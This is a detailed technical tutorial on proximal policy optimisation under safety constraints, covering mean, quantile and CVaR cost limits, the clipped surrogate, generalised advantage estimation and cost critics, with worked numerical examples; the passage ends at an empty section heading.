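# Proximal policy optimisation under safety constraints: the policy loss, the value loss and the KL penalty when average or tail costs are limited

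## Choosing the constraint: average cost, a quantile or the average of the tail

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a 2017 reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a neural network to choose actions by trial and error. Researchers use it to train simulated robots and language models. In each round of training, the network acts for a while, and PPO then lowers two losses. The policy loss, or clipped surrogate, makes actions more likely if they earned more reward than expected, but removes the benefit of moving too far from the network that collected the data. The value loss trains a second network to predict future reward.

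Neither loss includes harm, except through the reward. Safe reinforcement learning treats harm separately. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines the field's goal as maximising cumulative reward while satisfying safety constraints, in both training and deployment. The same policy can incur no cost in one episode and a high cost in the next, so a constraint has to limit some statistic of the cost: its average, a level it rarely exceeds, or its average over the worst episodes. This choice comes before any change to PPO, and it matters because a policy that is safe by one of these standards can be plainly unsafe by another.

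### States, rewards and costs

At each time step, an agent observes a state s (for a robot, its sensor readings) and takes an action a (say, a force on each wheel). The environment then moves to a new state and returns a numerical reward r. The agent's policy π gives the probability π(a|s) that it takes action a in state s. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as 1,000 time steps of driving.

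If the chances of each next state depend only on the current state and action, the whole arrangement is a Markov decision process. Its last ingredient is a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which weights near rewards above distant ones. The return of an episode is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

and the ordinary goal is a policy with the highest expected return, J(π). The sum runs for ever, which suits theorems better than robots. *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2020) reconciles the two with an absorbing state: when the episode ends, the agent enters a state that it never leaves and that pays no reward.

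A cost is a non-negative number that the environment returns at each step, alongside the reward, to represent something the designer does not want. The benchmark *CRAX* (2026) contains typical examples: a cost whenever the agent exceeds a speed limit, leaves the permitted region or lets a restricted limb touch the ground, and a cost that grows as the agent rises above a height threshold. Training on reward alone does not keep such costs low. In the results of *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), another benchmark, ordinary PPO incurred 1.8 times the permitted cost on one navigation task, 7.6 times on another and almost 37 times on a task with a speed limit.

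The constrained Markov decision process, which Kushwaha and colleagues credit to Eitan Altman's work of 1999, adds one or more costs to the problem and a limit for each. With a single cost it reads

maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where J_c(π) is the expected discounted sum of costs and d is the cost limit. A policy that respects the limit is feasible. One could instead subtract the cost from the reward, but that needs an exchange rate between collisions and progress, and few designers could name one. Most could say how many collisions they would tolerate. (The algorithms do end up with an exchange rate, the Lagrange multiplier λ, but they find it during training.)

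Altman showed that in finite problems some optimal policy follows the same rule at every time step, though it may have to choose at random. For example, suppose a fast route always costs 30, a slow route always costs 0, and the average cost is limited to d = 15. The best feasible policy picks the fast route at random with probability 1/2, which is as often as the limit allows. Its average cost is exactly 15, but its cost exceeds 15 in half of all episodes.

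PPO improves a policy by following the policy gradient, the direction in which to change the network's weights so that expected return rises fastest. The gradient depends on each action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. Updates make actions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Cost has its own advantage, A_c, which is positive for actions that cost more than the average. For a limit on average cost, *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Cho and colleagues, 2022) replaces the reward advantage A_r in the gradient with A_r − λA_c. This works because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so the expected cost can be divided among individual actions. A quantile can't be divided this way, so Jung and colleagues had to derive an approximation to use one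 in their PPO-based method, QCPO.

### Three limits on the same cost

Let X be the total cost of one episode, which varies from episode to episode. The three constraints are:

- Mean: E[X] ≤ d.
- Quantile: q_u(X) ≤ d, where q_u(X) is the smallest x for which P(X ≤ x) ≥ u.
- CVaR: CVaR_u(X) ≤ d, where CVaR_u(X) is the average cost in the worst 1 − u share of episodes.

In finance, the u-quantile is called value at risk, and CVaR is short for conditional value at risk. With u = 0.9, at least nine in ten episodes have a cost no higher than the quantile, and CVaR is the average cost of the costliest tenth.

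Limiting the quantile q_u(X) to d is equivalent to limiting the outage probability, P(X > d), to 1 − u. If q_u(X) ≤ d, then P(X ≤ d) ≥ P(X ≤ q_u(X)) ≥ u, so the outage probability is at most 1 − u. Conversely, if the outage probability is at most 1 − u, then P(X ≤ d) ≥ u, so d satisfies the condition in the definition of the quantile. The quantile is the smallest value that satisfies it, so it cannot exceed d. A designer who wants at most one episode in ten to have a cost above d should therefore limit the 0.9-quantile to d. Jung and colleagues limit the quantile because they judged the outage probability itself too hard to turn into a policy loss.

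A CVaR limit with the same d and u is stricter. Every episode in the worst tenth has a cost of at least the 0.9-quantile, so their average cost is at least that high, and CVaR_u(X) ≤ d implies q_u(X) ≤ d. Rockafellar and Uryasev likewise note in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* that an investment portfolio with low CVaR necessarily has low value at risk. The average cost of the worst tenth is also at least the average over all episodes, so the CVaR limit keeps the mean at or below d as well, but keeping the quantile or the mean below d does not guarantee that the CVaR limit is met.

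### Three policies and a limit of 15

Take d = 15, u = 0.9 and three invented policies.

| Policy | Cost of an episode | Mean | Outage probability | 0.9-quantile | CVaR at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 in 95% of episodes, 200 in 5% | 10 | 0.05 | 0 | 100 |
| B | always 14 | 14 | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| C | 5 in 70% of episodes, 20 in 30% | 9.5 | 0.30 | 20 | 20 |

All three policies satisfy the mean limit. Only C exceeds the quantile limit, while both A and C exceed the CVaR limit. Only B satisfies all three limits, even though it has the highest average cost.

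A common formula for CVaR gives the wrong value for policy A. The costliest tenth of A's episodes consists of the 5% that cost 200 and another 5% that cost nothing, so its CVaR is 100. Jung and colleagues, like many others, define CVaR as the expected cost given that the cost is at least the quantile. A's quantile is 0, and every episode costs at least 0, so this formula averages over all episodes and gives 10. Policy A would then satisfy a limit of 15.

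For costs with a continuous distribution the formula is correct, and Jung and colleagues do assume one. Their own robot, however, receives a cost of 1 for each step in which it touches an obstacle, and totals of that kind come in whole numbers. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, warned that definitions of the tail average which agree for continuous losses can differ once the distribution has jumps. The general definition, which Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, set out, splits the block of episodes that sits exactly at the quantile:

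CVaR_u = w · q_u + (1 − w) · E[X | X > q_u], with w = (P(X ≤ q_u) − u) / (1 − u)

For A, w is (0.95 − 0.9) / 0.1 = 0.5, so CVaR is half of 0 plus half of 200, which is 100. If the quantile is the highest possible cost, as it is for B and C, CVaR equals the quantile. An equivalent formula needs neither w nor a special case. CVaR_u is the minimum over all numbers z of z + E[max(X − z, 0)] / (1 − u). For A, the minimum is at z = 0, where the expression is 10 / 0.1, again 100.

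The 200 can be replaced by an arbitrary cost L. *BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026), a paper on a PPO variant for rare high costs, uses almost the same policy to argue against limiting the mean. If 95% of episodes cost nothing, the rest can cost L each as long as 0.05L stays within the budget, so a budget of 15 allows L up to 300. The policy's CVaR is L/2, so a CVaR limit of 15 allows L only up to 30. A limit on the 0.9-quantile allows any L, because that quantile is 0 however large L is.

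That tolerance depends on u. The quantile of policy A is still 0 at u = 0.95 but 200 at u = 0.96. CVaR rises continuously from 100 at u = 0.9 to 200 at u = 0.95 and stays there. Someone who constrains the quantile at u = 0.9 has in effect accepted a disaster in one episode out of twenty, however large, perhaps without noticing.

### What speaks for each limit

The mean is the easiest of the three to estimate, because every episode contributes to it, and the easiest to optimise. In small problems with known dynamics, linear programming finds the best policy because, as Kushwaha and colleagues note, the expected reward and expected cost are both linear in how often a policy visits each state and action. The mean can also suit an operator who runs thousands of episodes and pays for the damage. The total bill will be roughly the mean times the number of episodes, and the operator may not care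 how the damage is spread across them.

A limit on the mean, though, guarantees little about single episodes. Since costs are never negative, Markov's inequality gives P(X > d) ≤ E[X]/d, but when the mean equals the limit, that bound is 1 and therefore uninformative. Using it to guarantee an outage probability of at most 10% when d = 15 would require a mean of at most 1.5, and policy B would fail that requirement even though its cost never exceeds 15. Jung and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian, which is PPO with a limit on average cost, on four simulated navigation tasks with d = 15. The average cost settled near 15, as intended, but between 30% and 35% of episodes exceeded the limit. They were promoting a rival method, but the result is unsurprising, because when costs vary around an average equal to the limit, some episodes must exceed it.

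A quantile suits a designer who has to meet an accident rate. Jung and colleagues give the example of a company that builds self-driving cars and must guarantee a certain probability of accidents. They contrast it with an insurer, who needs to know how severe the bad cases are in order to set a premium. CVaR suits the insurer better. The choice also depends on what the cost measures. The amount by which the cost exceeds the limit matters a great deal if the cost counts collisions with people, but it may hardly matter if passing the limit is itself the failure, as when a battery is flat or a patient has had too much of a drug.

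Sarykalin and colleagues note that a quantile ignores the size of the costs beyond it, which permits large uncontrolled risks but also makes estimates more stable, because the far tail is the part of a distribution that people know least about. CVaR can perform badly on new data when the model of the tail is poor. In a sample of 100 episodes at u = 0.9, the CVaR estimate averages the ten costliest episodes. If one of those ten costs 2,000 instead of 20, the CVaR estimate rises by 198, while the sample mean rises by about 20 and the estimated quantile doesn't change. Hou and colleagues report that CVaR gradients from sampled episodes can also become noisier in proportion to 1/(1 − u), which is a factor of ten between u = 0.9 and u = 0.99. A trustworthy tail estimate always takes more episodes than an estimate of the mean, and how many more has to be settled at the testing stage.

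Finance practitioners also value CVaR highly because it is a coherent risk measure, which means, among other things, that the risk of two combined portfolios never exceeds the sum of their separate risks. It is also convex in a portfolio's holdings, which makes it far easier to optimise than value at risk. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* extends the theory to loss distributions with jumps. Convexity matters much less as a reason to choose CVaR for PPO, because expected cost, quantile and CVaR are all generally non-convex in the weights of a neural network.

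Some applications allow no violations. Kushwaha and colleagues mention torque limits on a robot arm, which must hold at every step because a single excess can ruin the hardware. One way to approach this is to set d = 0, as *SB-TRPO* (2025) does for the methods it compares. Because costs are never negative, a mean or CVaR of 0 requires the cost to be 0 with probability one. A quantile of 0 does not, since policy A meets that limit and still sometimes incurs a cost.

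### Discounted and undiscounted cost

So far, "the total cost of an episode" has meant two different quantities. It is nearly always the discounted sum, c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …, in the equations of a constrained Markov decision process, but usually the undiscounted sum in tables of results.

Jung and colleagues use γ = 0.99 and episodes of up to 1,000 steps, so the discounted and plain totals differ greatly. A collision in the first step counts 1, one 100 steps later counts 0.37, and one 500 steps later counts less than 0.007. If a plain total of 15 is spread evenly over 1,000 steps, the discounted total is about 1.5. A limit of 15 on the discounted total would therefore be about ten times looser than the same limit on the plain total, and late collisions would barely count towards it.

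Benchmarks measure cost per episode. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Safety Gymnasium as designed around budgets for expected cumulative cost, with a native limit of 25, and *Safety-Gymnasium* reports episode cost as a multiple of the limit. *SB-TRPO* calls reward and cost, averaged over the last 50 training episodes, the standard metrics. Such averages are only relevant to the mean constraint. An average of 24 against a limit of 25 doesn't show whether the policy behaves like A, B or C.

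Implementations often mix discounted and undiscounted costs. In QCPO, the networks that predict reward and cost use a discount of 0.99, while the rule that adjusts the Lagrange multiplier uses the quantile of the summed costs of 100 sampled trajectories. The limit then applies to something close to what the results report, but the advantages for individual actions still come from discounted predictions. Hou and colleagues state their problem with a discounted sum but run their experiments with a limit on cost per step. This third quantity can differ from the other two when episodes vary in length. At the same cost per step, an episode of 1,000 steps has ten times the total cost of one of 100.

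The mismatch matters most for guarantees. Constrained policy optimization (2017), on which much later work builds, has an upper bound on how far one update can push the discounted cost over its limit. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) calls that framework problematic when the constraint is undiscounted, and proves a corresponding bound for the long-run average cost per step. Without such a result, a theorem about the discounted sum gives no useful bound on the episode totals in a results table, even if the same d appears in both.

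## PPO's policy loss: the clipped surrogate step by step

Most of the methods for limiting cost change the advantages in PPO's policy loss. The loss is easier to follow without cost, so we start with reward alone.

### Reusing a batch

A plain policy gradient method collects a batch of experience, takes one gradient step and discards the batch, because the gradient is an average over the current policy's actions and the step changes that policy. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) wanted to take many steps per batch. They noted that taking repeated steps on the plain loss with the same data is not well justified, and in their trials it often led to destructively large updates.

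The data need reweighting. Suppose that in some state the old policy goes left with probability 0.2 and right with probability 0.8, and that the advantages are +4 for left and −1 for right. In 100 visits it goes left about 20 times. A new policy that goes left with probability 0.3 would have an average advantage of 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5. The old data give the same answer if every left turn counts 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 times and every right turn 0.7/0.8 = 0.875 times, since (20 × 1.5 × 4 − 80 × 0.875 × 1)/100 is also 0.5. These weights are the probability ratios:

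ρ = π(a|s) / π_old(a|s)

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that code computes the probability ratio by subtracting the old log-probability of the action from the new one and exponentiating the difference.

The average of ρA over the batch is the unclipped surrogate. It corrects for the new policy choosing different actions in a state, but not for it reaching different states. An exact correction at step t would multiply the ratios of all actions up to t, and a hundred ratios of 1.05 multiply to about 130, so a few trajectories would dominate the average. PPO uses only the current action's ratio and keeps using the old policy's advantages. *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (Döring, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) proves for finite problems that the resulting error in the gradient is at most proportional to the distance between the new weights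 and the old ones. (The clip in that paper ignores the sign of the advantage, unlike PPO's.) The first step on a batch is an ordinary policy gradient step, and later steps become less reliable as the policy moves away from the old one.

### Why the unclipped surrogate goes too far

In the example, the surrogate is highest if the policy always goes left. The ratio is then 5 and the surrogate is 4, eight times its value for the smaller change to 0.3. But the advantage of +4 is an estimate, perhaps from a few lucky runs, and it measures the benefit of taking this one action and then following the old policy again. The surrogate doesn't correct for either problem, so an optimiser that takes hundreds of steps per batch can exploit the errors.

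Schulman and colleagues compared the surrogate with and without clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs on each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The unclipped surrogate averaged −0.39, worse than a random policy, because of a very low score on one task. Clipping averaged 0.76 with ε = 0.1, 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and 0.70 with ε = 0.3. With ε = 0.2, it also scored higher than the penalties on policy change that they tried.

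### What the clip does and what the minimum does

The clipped surrogate is the batch average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

PPO maximises the clipped surrogate, so the policy loss is its negative. The clip function leaves the probability ratio ρ unchanged if it lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and otherwise replaces it with the nearest endpoint. With ε = 0.2, the interval runs from 0.8 to 1.2. Outside the interval, the clipped term is constant, so its gradient is zero.

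The clipped term alone would make a poor objective. If updates meant for other samples lower a good action's ratio to 0.7, the clipped term stays at 0.8A and its gradient is zero, so this sample can no longer help restore the action's probability. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) tested clipping without the minimum and found that it performed extremely badly.

The minimum selects the lower of the two terms. It therefore ignores a change in the ratio outside the interval if the change would improve the objective, and counts it if the change makes the objective worse. For ε = 0.2 the four cases outside the interval are:

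| Advantage | Ratio | ρA | Clipped term | Objective | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | zero |
| +1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | not zero: raises the action's probability |
| −1 | 1.3 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | not zero: lowers the action's probability |
| −1 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | zero |

If a good action is already 30% more likely than under the old policy, raising its probability further brings no gain, and the same is true of lowering the probability of a bad action that is already 30% less likely. If the policy has moved the wrong way, the full gradient remains and pushes it back. OpenAI's tutorial *Proximal Policy Optimization* reduces the formula to min(ρ, 1 + ε)·A for a positive advantage and max(ρ, 1 − ε)·A for a negative one, which gives the same values and is easier to remember.

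The two corrections differ in strength because the gradient of ρ equals ρ times the gradient of the action's log-probability. A bad action with a ratio of 5 gets five times the weight it had at the start. A good action whose ratio has fallen to 0.1 gets only a tenth of its starting weight, so good actions that have become rare recover slowly.

PPO updates often move an action's probability in the wrong direction, against the sign of its advantage. In *Directional-Clamp PPO*, Karpel, Sabach and colleagues (2025) logged probability ratios throughout training on simulated robots. About 35% of samples with a negative advantage had become more likely, and about 40% of those with a positive advantage had become less likely. If the updates were unrelated to the advantages, I would expect roughly 50%. Most of these moves were small. Only 6% to 7% of samples had gone the wrong way by more than a tuned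 margin, and making the loss steeper beyond that margin cut the share by about a third. I would not count every wrong-way move as a mistake, because an advantage estimated from one trajectory often has the wrong sign.

Clipping has no effect inside the interval, and the gradient can grow there. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) examines this for language models, where each action is a token. The gradient with respect to the chosen token's score has size |A|·π(1 − π)/π_old. If a token with a negative advantage starts at probability 0.9, π(1 − π) is 0.09. It rises to 0.20 at probability 0.72, where the ratio reaches 0.8 and the clip takes effect, so the gradient more than doubles before clipping removes it. In the paper's training runs, samples with negative advantages dominated the updates for this sort of reason.

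### The training loop

PPO repeats the following steps:

1. Run the current policy, which from now on is the old policy, for a fixed number of time steps. Store each state, action and reward, and the log-probability of each action.
2. Estimate an advantage for every action with the help of the value network, whose own loss is the subject of the next section.
3. Normalise the advantages: subtract their mean and divide by their standard deviation.
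4. Shuffle the batch, split it into minibatches and take one gradient step on each. One pass through the batch is an epoch. Do several epochs, recomputing the ratios at every step but keeping the advantages and the old log-probabilities fixed.
5. Discard the batch and start again with the updated policy.

*KLip-PPO* (Colletti and Holzinger, 2026) gives the standard settings of two popular code libraries as 2,048 time steps per batch, minibatches of 64 and ten epochs. These settings produce 32 gradient steps per epoch and 320 per batch, and every ratio is exactly 1 at the first step of each batch.

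Normalising an advantage can change its sign. If the batch mean is 0.5, subtracting it turns an advantage of 0.3 into −0.2. PPO then makes that action less likely, and the clip acts at a probability ratio of 0.8 instead of 1.2. Dividing by the standard deviation stops the size of the policy update from depending on the units of reward.

How many steps should a batch supply? Döring and colleagues have a bound that shows the trade-off. With exact gradients, C batches and K gradient steps per batch, the smallest squared gradient of the return reached in training is at most

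2Δ/(ηCK) + η²(K − 1)(2K − 1)R²G²/6

where η is the step size, Δ is the initial gap to the best possible return, and R and G are constants of the problem. Extra steps shrink the first term and enlarge the second, which comes from the stale data. Going from 10 steps to 20 halves the first term and multiplies the second by 4.3. For a large enough K, the step size that minimises a slightly looser version of the bound is proportional to 1/K, so someone who doubles the number of steps should roughly halve their size. The constants are unknown in practice, which leaves the bound useful as a guide to direction only.

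### What clipping leaves unbounded

The policy can still move far enough to push ratios outside the interval from 0.8 to 1.2. A zero gradient in the table means only that this one sample no longer contributes to the update. The other samples still do, and they change the same network weights. Suppose a robot turned left in two similar corridors, both times with a positive advantage, and the ratios are now 1.25 and 1.1. The sample at 1.1 still makes turning left more likely, and because the network gives similar outputs for both corridors, the ratio of 1.25 rises too.

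Wang and colleagues proved in general that if the direction of the overall update would raise ρA for a sample already beyond its clip, a small enough step moves that sample's ratio even further out. They checked a million samples and found this condition in 25% to 45% of them, depending on the task. With ε = 0.2, the ratios exceeded 4 on almost all their tasks. Momentum can also keep a ratio moving after its own gradient has vanished, because Adam, the usual optimiser, steps along a running average of recent gradients.

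Even when the ratio is inside the interval, the policy as a whole may have changed a lot, because PPO computes the ratio only for the action the agent took. Suppose a car brakes with probability 0.5, swerves with probability 0.25 and accelerates with probability 0.25, and that this time it braked. The new policy still brakes with probability 0.5, but swerves with probability one in a million and accelerates nearly half the time. The ratio for braking is exactly 1. The KL divergence from the old policy to the new one, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, is about 2.9, and it grows without limit as the probability of swerving approaches zero. By comparison, OpenAI's code stops taking gradient steps on a batch once the mean KL divergence passes a threshold, usually 0.01 or 0.05. The tutorial recommends this because the clipped loss can still produce a policy too far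 from the old one.

Recent theory has not shown that clipping keeps successive policies close. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) has to assume a separate KL budget at every step within a batch, and it treats clipping as a source of bias that must be controlled. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explicitly warns that clipping is neither a hard limit on the update nor a safety guarantee. Any theorem about constrained PPO that needs successive policies to be close must therefore ensure this by something other than clipping.

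### How much clipping contributes to performance

*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known challenge to clipping. It describes nine additions in the standard PPO code that the 2017 paper barely described or left out, such as rescaling the rewards, normalising the observations and lowering the learning rate over time. To separate the effect of these additions from that of the clip, it tests PPO-M, which keeps the clip without the additions, and PPO-NoClip, which removes the clip and uses whichever additions work best. It also tests PPO's predecessor, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which maximises the unclipped surrogate under an explicit limit on KL divergence, and TRPO+, which is TRPO with the additions. Each figure below is the average reward of at least 80 trained agents on a simulated walking or hopping task.

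| Method | Clip | Extras | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | yes | yes | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO-M | yes | no | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO-NoClip | no | yes | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |
| TRPO | no | no | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO+ | no | yes | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |

The extras mattered more than the choice between PPO and TRPO, and PPO without clipping beat PPO without the extras on all three tasks. Engstrom and colleagues concluded that clipping is not necessary for high performance. Like Wang and colleagues, they found that the largest probability ratios regularly exceeded 1 + ε. The mean KL divergence still stayed low in well-tuned runs, so updates changed the policy little on average even though they changed the probabilities of a few actions a great deal.

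I think the conclusion about performance needs two qualifications. On Walker2d, PPO-NoClip scored 13% below PPO, and the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. The tuned learning rate for PPO-NoClip's policy was also five to seven and a half times smaller than PPO's, and small steps, like clipping, keep the policy close to the old one. The smaller learning rate probably explains much of the contrast with the 2017 result, in which Schulman and colleagues removed the clip without changing the other settings and scored below a random policy.

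A newer test in *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* (2025) fits that reading. It trains an image generator using PPO with and without clipping, under the same configuration. On all three tasks, the unclipped version improved at first, then became less stable and finished with a lower reward. Because the unclipped version wasn't tuned separately, the experiment can't show that clipping is indispensable. Colletti and Holzinger's 2026 experiments can't show this either, because they compare clipping with KL penalties and include no run that uses neither. They do show that the clip's gradient can be written exactly as the gradient of a penalty with a separate weight for each sample. On present evidence, clipping makes PPO tolerate larger steps and less careful tuning, and a lower learning rate can replace much of its effect if the tuning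 is careful.

### Signs of trouble in a run

The loss does not bound the size of the update, so the update has to be monitored during training. Most PPO code logs the share of samples with ratios outside the clipping interval. This usually includes samples whose ratios moved in the wrong direction, which still have a gradient, so it overstates the share with zero gradient. If the share is zero, clipping had no effect. If it is high within the first epoch, the learning rate is probably too large. If it rises only in the last epochs, fewer and fewer samples are contributing to the update, and training with fewer epochs may work just as well.

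The largest and smallest ratios are worth a separate plot. The mean ratio is nearly useless because, averaged over the old policy's actions, it is always exactly 1, however far the new policy has moved. In the left-or-right example, the mean is 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.875 = 1.

A third warning is a sudden fall in reward after an increase in the number of epochs. In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) trained PPO on six Atari games and four simulated robots while varying the number of epochs per batch. Performance collapsed in three of the games and on three of the robots. It collapsed sooner with more epochs, but with enough training it collapsed at every setting they tried. Most units in the policy network's last hidden layer had stopped responding, so the policy had the same near-random distribution over actions in every state. Clipping did not prevent this, which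 makes sense if the network can hardly tell states apart, because an update for one state then changes the policy in all of them.

The usual check for a policy that has stopped exploring misses this failure because the actions are highly random after the collapse. Measuring how much the action probabilities differ between states is more informative. In Moalla and colleagues' runs, the policies did not recover with further training. Under a cost limit, such a collapse would also erase any cost-limiting behaviour the policy had learned, which is a good reason to save copies of the network during training.

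## Value losses for reward and for cost

The clipped surrogate multiplies each probability ratio by an advantage, which PPO estimates with a second network, the critic. For a state s, the critic outputs V(s), a prediction of the discounted reward from s to the end of the episode. A cost limit usually requires a second critic that predicts cost. If its predictions are wrong, PPO can reinforce the actions that the limit is meant to suppress.

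### The squared error and its place in the objective

The value loss is the batch average of

(V(s) − V_targ)²

where V_targ is an estimate of the return from state s, computed from the collected data. Schulman and colleagues combine it with the policy objective and maximise

clipped surrogate − c₁ · value loss + c₂ · entropy

Entropy measures how randomly the policy chooses actions, so the last term rewards continued exploration. The coefficients c₁ and c₂ are set by hand. If the policy and the critic share layers, both losses change the shared weights, and c₁ determines how strongly the critic's loss affects them. If the networks are separate, neither loss affects the other network's weights, and c₁ only rescales the critic's gradient. Schulman and colleagues used separate networks and no entropy bonus when they compared surrogates on simulated robots, so the policy and value losses were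 independent.

When the same state leads to different returns, their mean is the prediction with the smallest average squared error. The mean is enough for an advantage, which compares an action with the policy's average, but not for a constraint on the tail.

### Generalised advantage estimation

After one step, the simplest estimate of an action's advantage is

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

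The one-step advantage estimate is the reward just received plus the critic's new prediction, minus its old prediction, V(s_t). It relies on the critic for all later rewards. Another estimate adds up all the rewards to the end of the episode and subtracts V(s_t), so it depends on chance at every later step. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) blends the two using the trace decay τ, a number between 0 and 1. Most papers write it as λ, which is also the usual letter for the Lagrange multiplier.

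A_t = δ_t + γτ·δ_{t+1} + (γτ)²·δ_{t+2} + …

Code computes this backwards from the last step, as A_t = δ_t + γτ·A_{t+1}. An example is a three-step episode in which only the last step gives a reward, with γ = 1 for simplicity.

| Step | Reward | V(s) | Advantage, τ = 0 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2.75 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 | −1 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

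With τ = 0, each advantage equals its δ. With τ = 0.5, the third advantage is 5, the second is −1 + 0.5 × 5 = 1.5, and the first is 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 2.75. The second advantage changes from negative to positive. Its δ is negative because the critic's prediction fell from 6 to 5 after the action, but the episode then earned 10. Whether PPO should discourage the action depends on whether the 10 was luck or the critic was wrong, and τ determines how much weight to give each explanation.

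The same calculation gives the critic's targets. Most code adds each advantage to the old prediction, which gives targets of 6.75, 7.5 and 10 for τ = 0.5. Jung and colleagues use the sampled return, which is 10 at all three steps.

PPO often stops collecting data in the middle of an episode, at some step T. The sum then ends with δ_{T−1}, which contains V(s_T) as a stand-in for all later rewards. (The 2017 paper prints the exponent of the last weight as T − t + 1. It should be T − t − 1.)

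### Clipping the value loss

Much PPO code replaces the squared error with

max( (V − V_targ)², (clip(V, V_old − ε, V_old + ε) − V_targ)² )

where V_old is the prediction from before the update. The idea is to restrain the critic in the same way as the policy. Suppose V_old is 4, the target is 10 and ε is 0.2. Once V passes 4.2, the clipped term stays at 5.8² = 33.64 and is the larger of the two, so this sample's gradient is zero. If V moves the wrong way, to 3.5, the unclipped term is larger and the gradient pushes it back.

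The main text of the 2017 paper has only the plain squared error. The clipped version comes from OpenAI's code, and Engstrom and colleagues listed it among the nine additions they found there. They trained agents with every combination of four of these additions and singled out reward scaling, learning-rate decay and network initialisation as important, but not value clipping. Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, trained over 250,000 agents on five simulated control tasks and found that value clipping hurt performance at every threshold they tried. The only arguments for it are the analogy with the policy loss and the success of code that included it.

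The analogy is imperfect because a probability ratio has no units, so 0.2 means the same on every task, while a value is measured in units of reward. At 0.2 per batch, the prediction in the example needs about 30 batches to rise from 4 to 10, unless updates on other samples move it further. Rescaling rewards reduces this problem, but costs are often left as raw counts, and a cost critic would need about 300 batches to rise from 0 to 60. The sensible default is to leave value clipping off, especially for cost.

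### A second critic for cost

The cost critic V_c(s) predicts the discounted cost from state s onwards. Its loss has the same form as the reward critic's, with a different target:

(V_c(s) − C_targ)²

*Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints* (Kim, Lee and Oh) omits the cost formulas because they follow from replacing reward with cost. GAE also applies to costs, with δ_t = c_t + γV_c(s_{t+1}) − V_c(s_t).

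Suppose the second action in the three-step episode hit an obstacle, so that the costs were 0, 1 and 0, and the cost critic had predicted 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1. With τ = 0.5, the cost advantages are 0.575, 0.55 and −0.1. With λ = 4, the three combined advantages A_r − λA_c are 0.45, −0.7 and 5.4, so PPO now discourages the action that hit the obstacle. The predicted cost rose after the first action, so PPO also encourages that action less.

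The critics can share layers with the policy or have their own networks. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei gave the policy and the value function separate networks. Jung and colleagues used one shared network for every output of QCPO, with two ordinary layers and a recurrent layer that retains information about earlier observations, actions, rewards and costs. When costs are rare, sharing can help the cost critic because it can use features learned from the more plentiful rewards, but sharing also exposes the policy to the cost critic's errors. Neither paper compares the two designs. Andrychowicz and colleagues compared them without costs, and separate networks performed better on four of their five tasks.

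Sharing layers between the reward and cost critics is riskier when reward and cost have different scales. If an episode's total reward is about 20 but its total cost can reach 200, the cost critic's errors can be ten times as large as the reward critic's, and their squares a hundred times as large. With equal loss coefficients, the shared layers would then mostly learn to predict cost. One remedy is to divide the cost targets by a typical cost before computing the loss, then multiply the predictions by the same value before computing advantages, so that λ and d keep their meaning. Separate networks also avoid this problem, although the size of the targets can still affect optimisation.

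Sparse costs are a problem in either design. The Safety Gym tasks of Ray and colleagues give a reward signal at every step, but a cost of 1 at unsafe steps and 0 at all others. A policy that just meets their limit of 25 per 1,000 steps incurs a cost on one step in forty. Costs can also be concentrated in a few episodes. If one episode in twenty has a total cost of 200 and the others have none, 21% of batches of 30 episodes, the size that Ray and colleagues used for their simpler robots, contain no cost. For batches of 12 episodes, about what QCPO collects, the share is 54%. Several epochs of training on such a batch pull the cost predictions towards 0.

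The value loss is a poor indicator of whether this has happened. For that policy, a critic that always predicts 0 at the start of an episode has an average squared error of 2,000, while one that predicts the correct mean of 10 has an error of 1,900, only 5% lower. A better check is to compare the average prediction at the start of episodes with the average discounted cost that follows.

### What a wrong cost critic does to the policy

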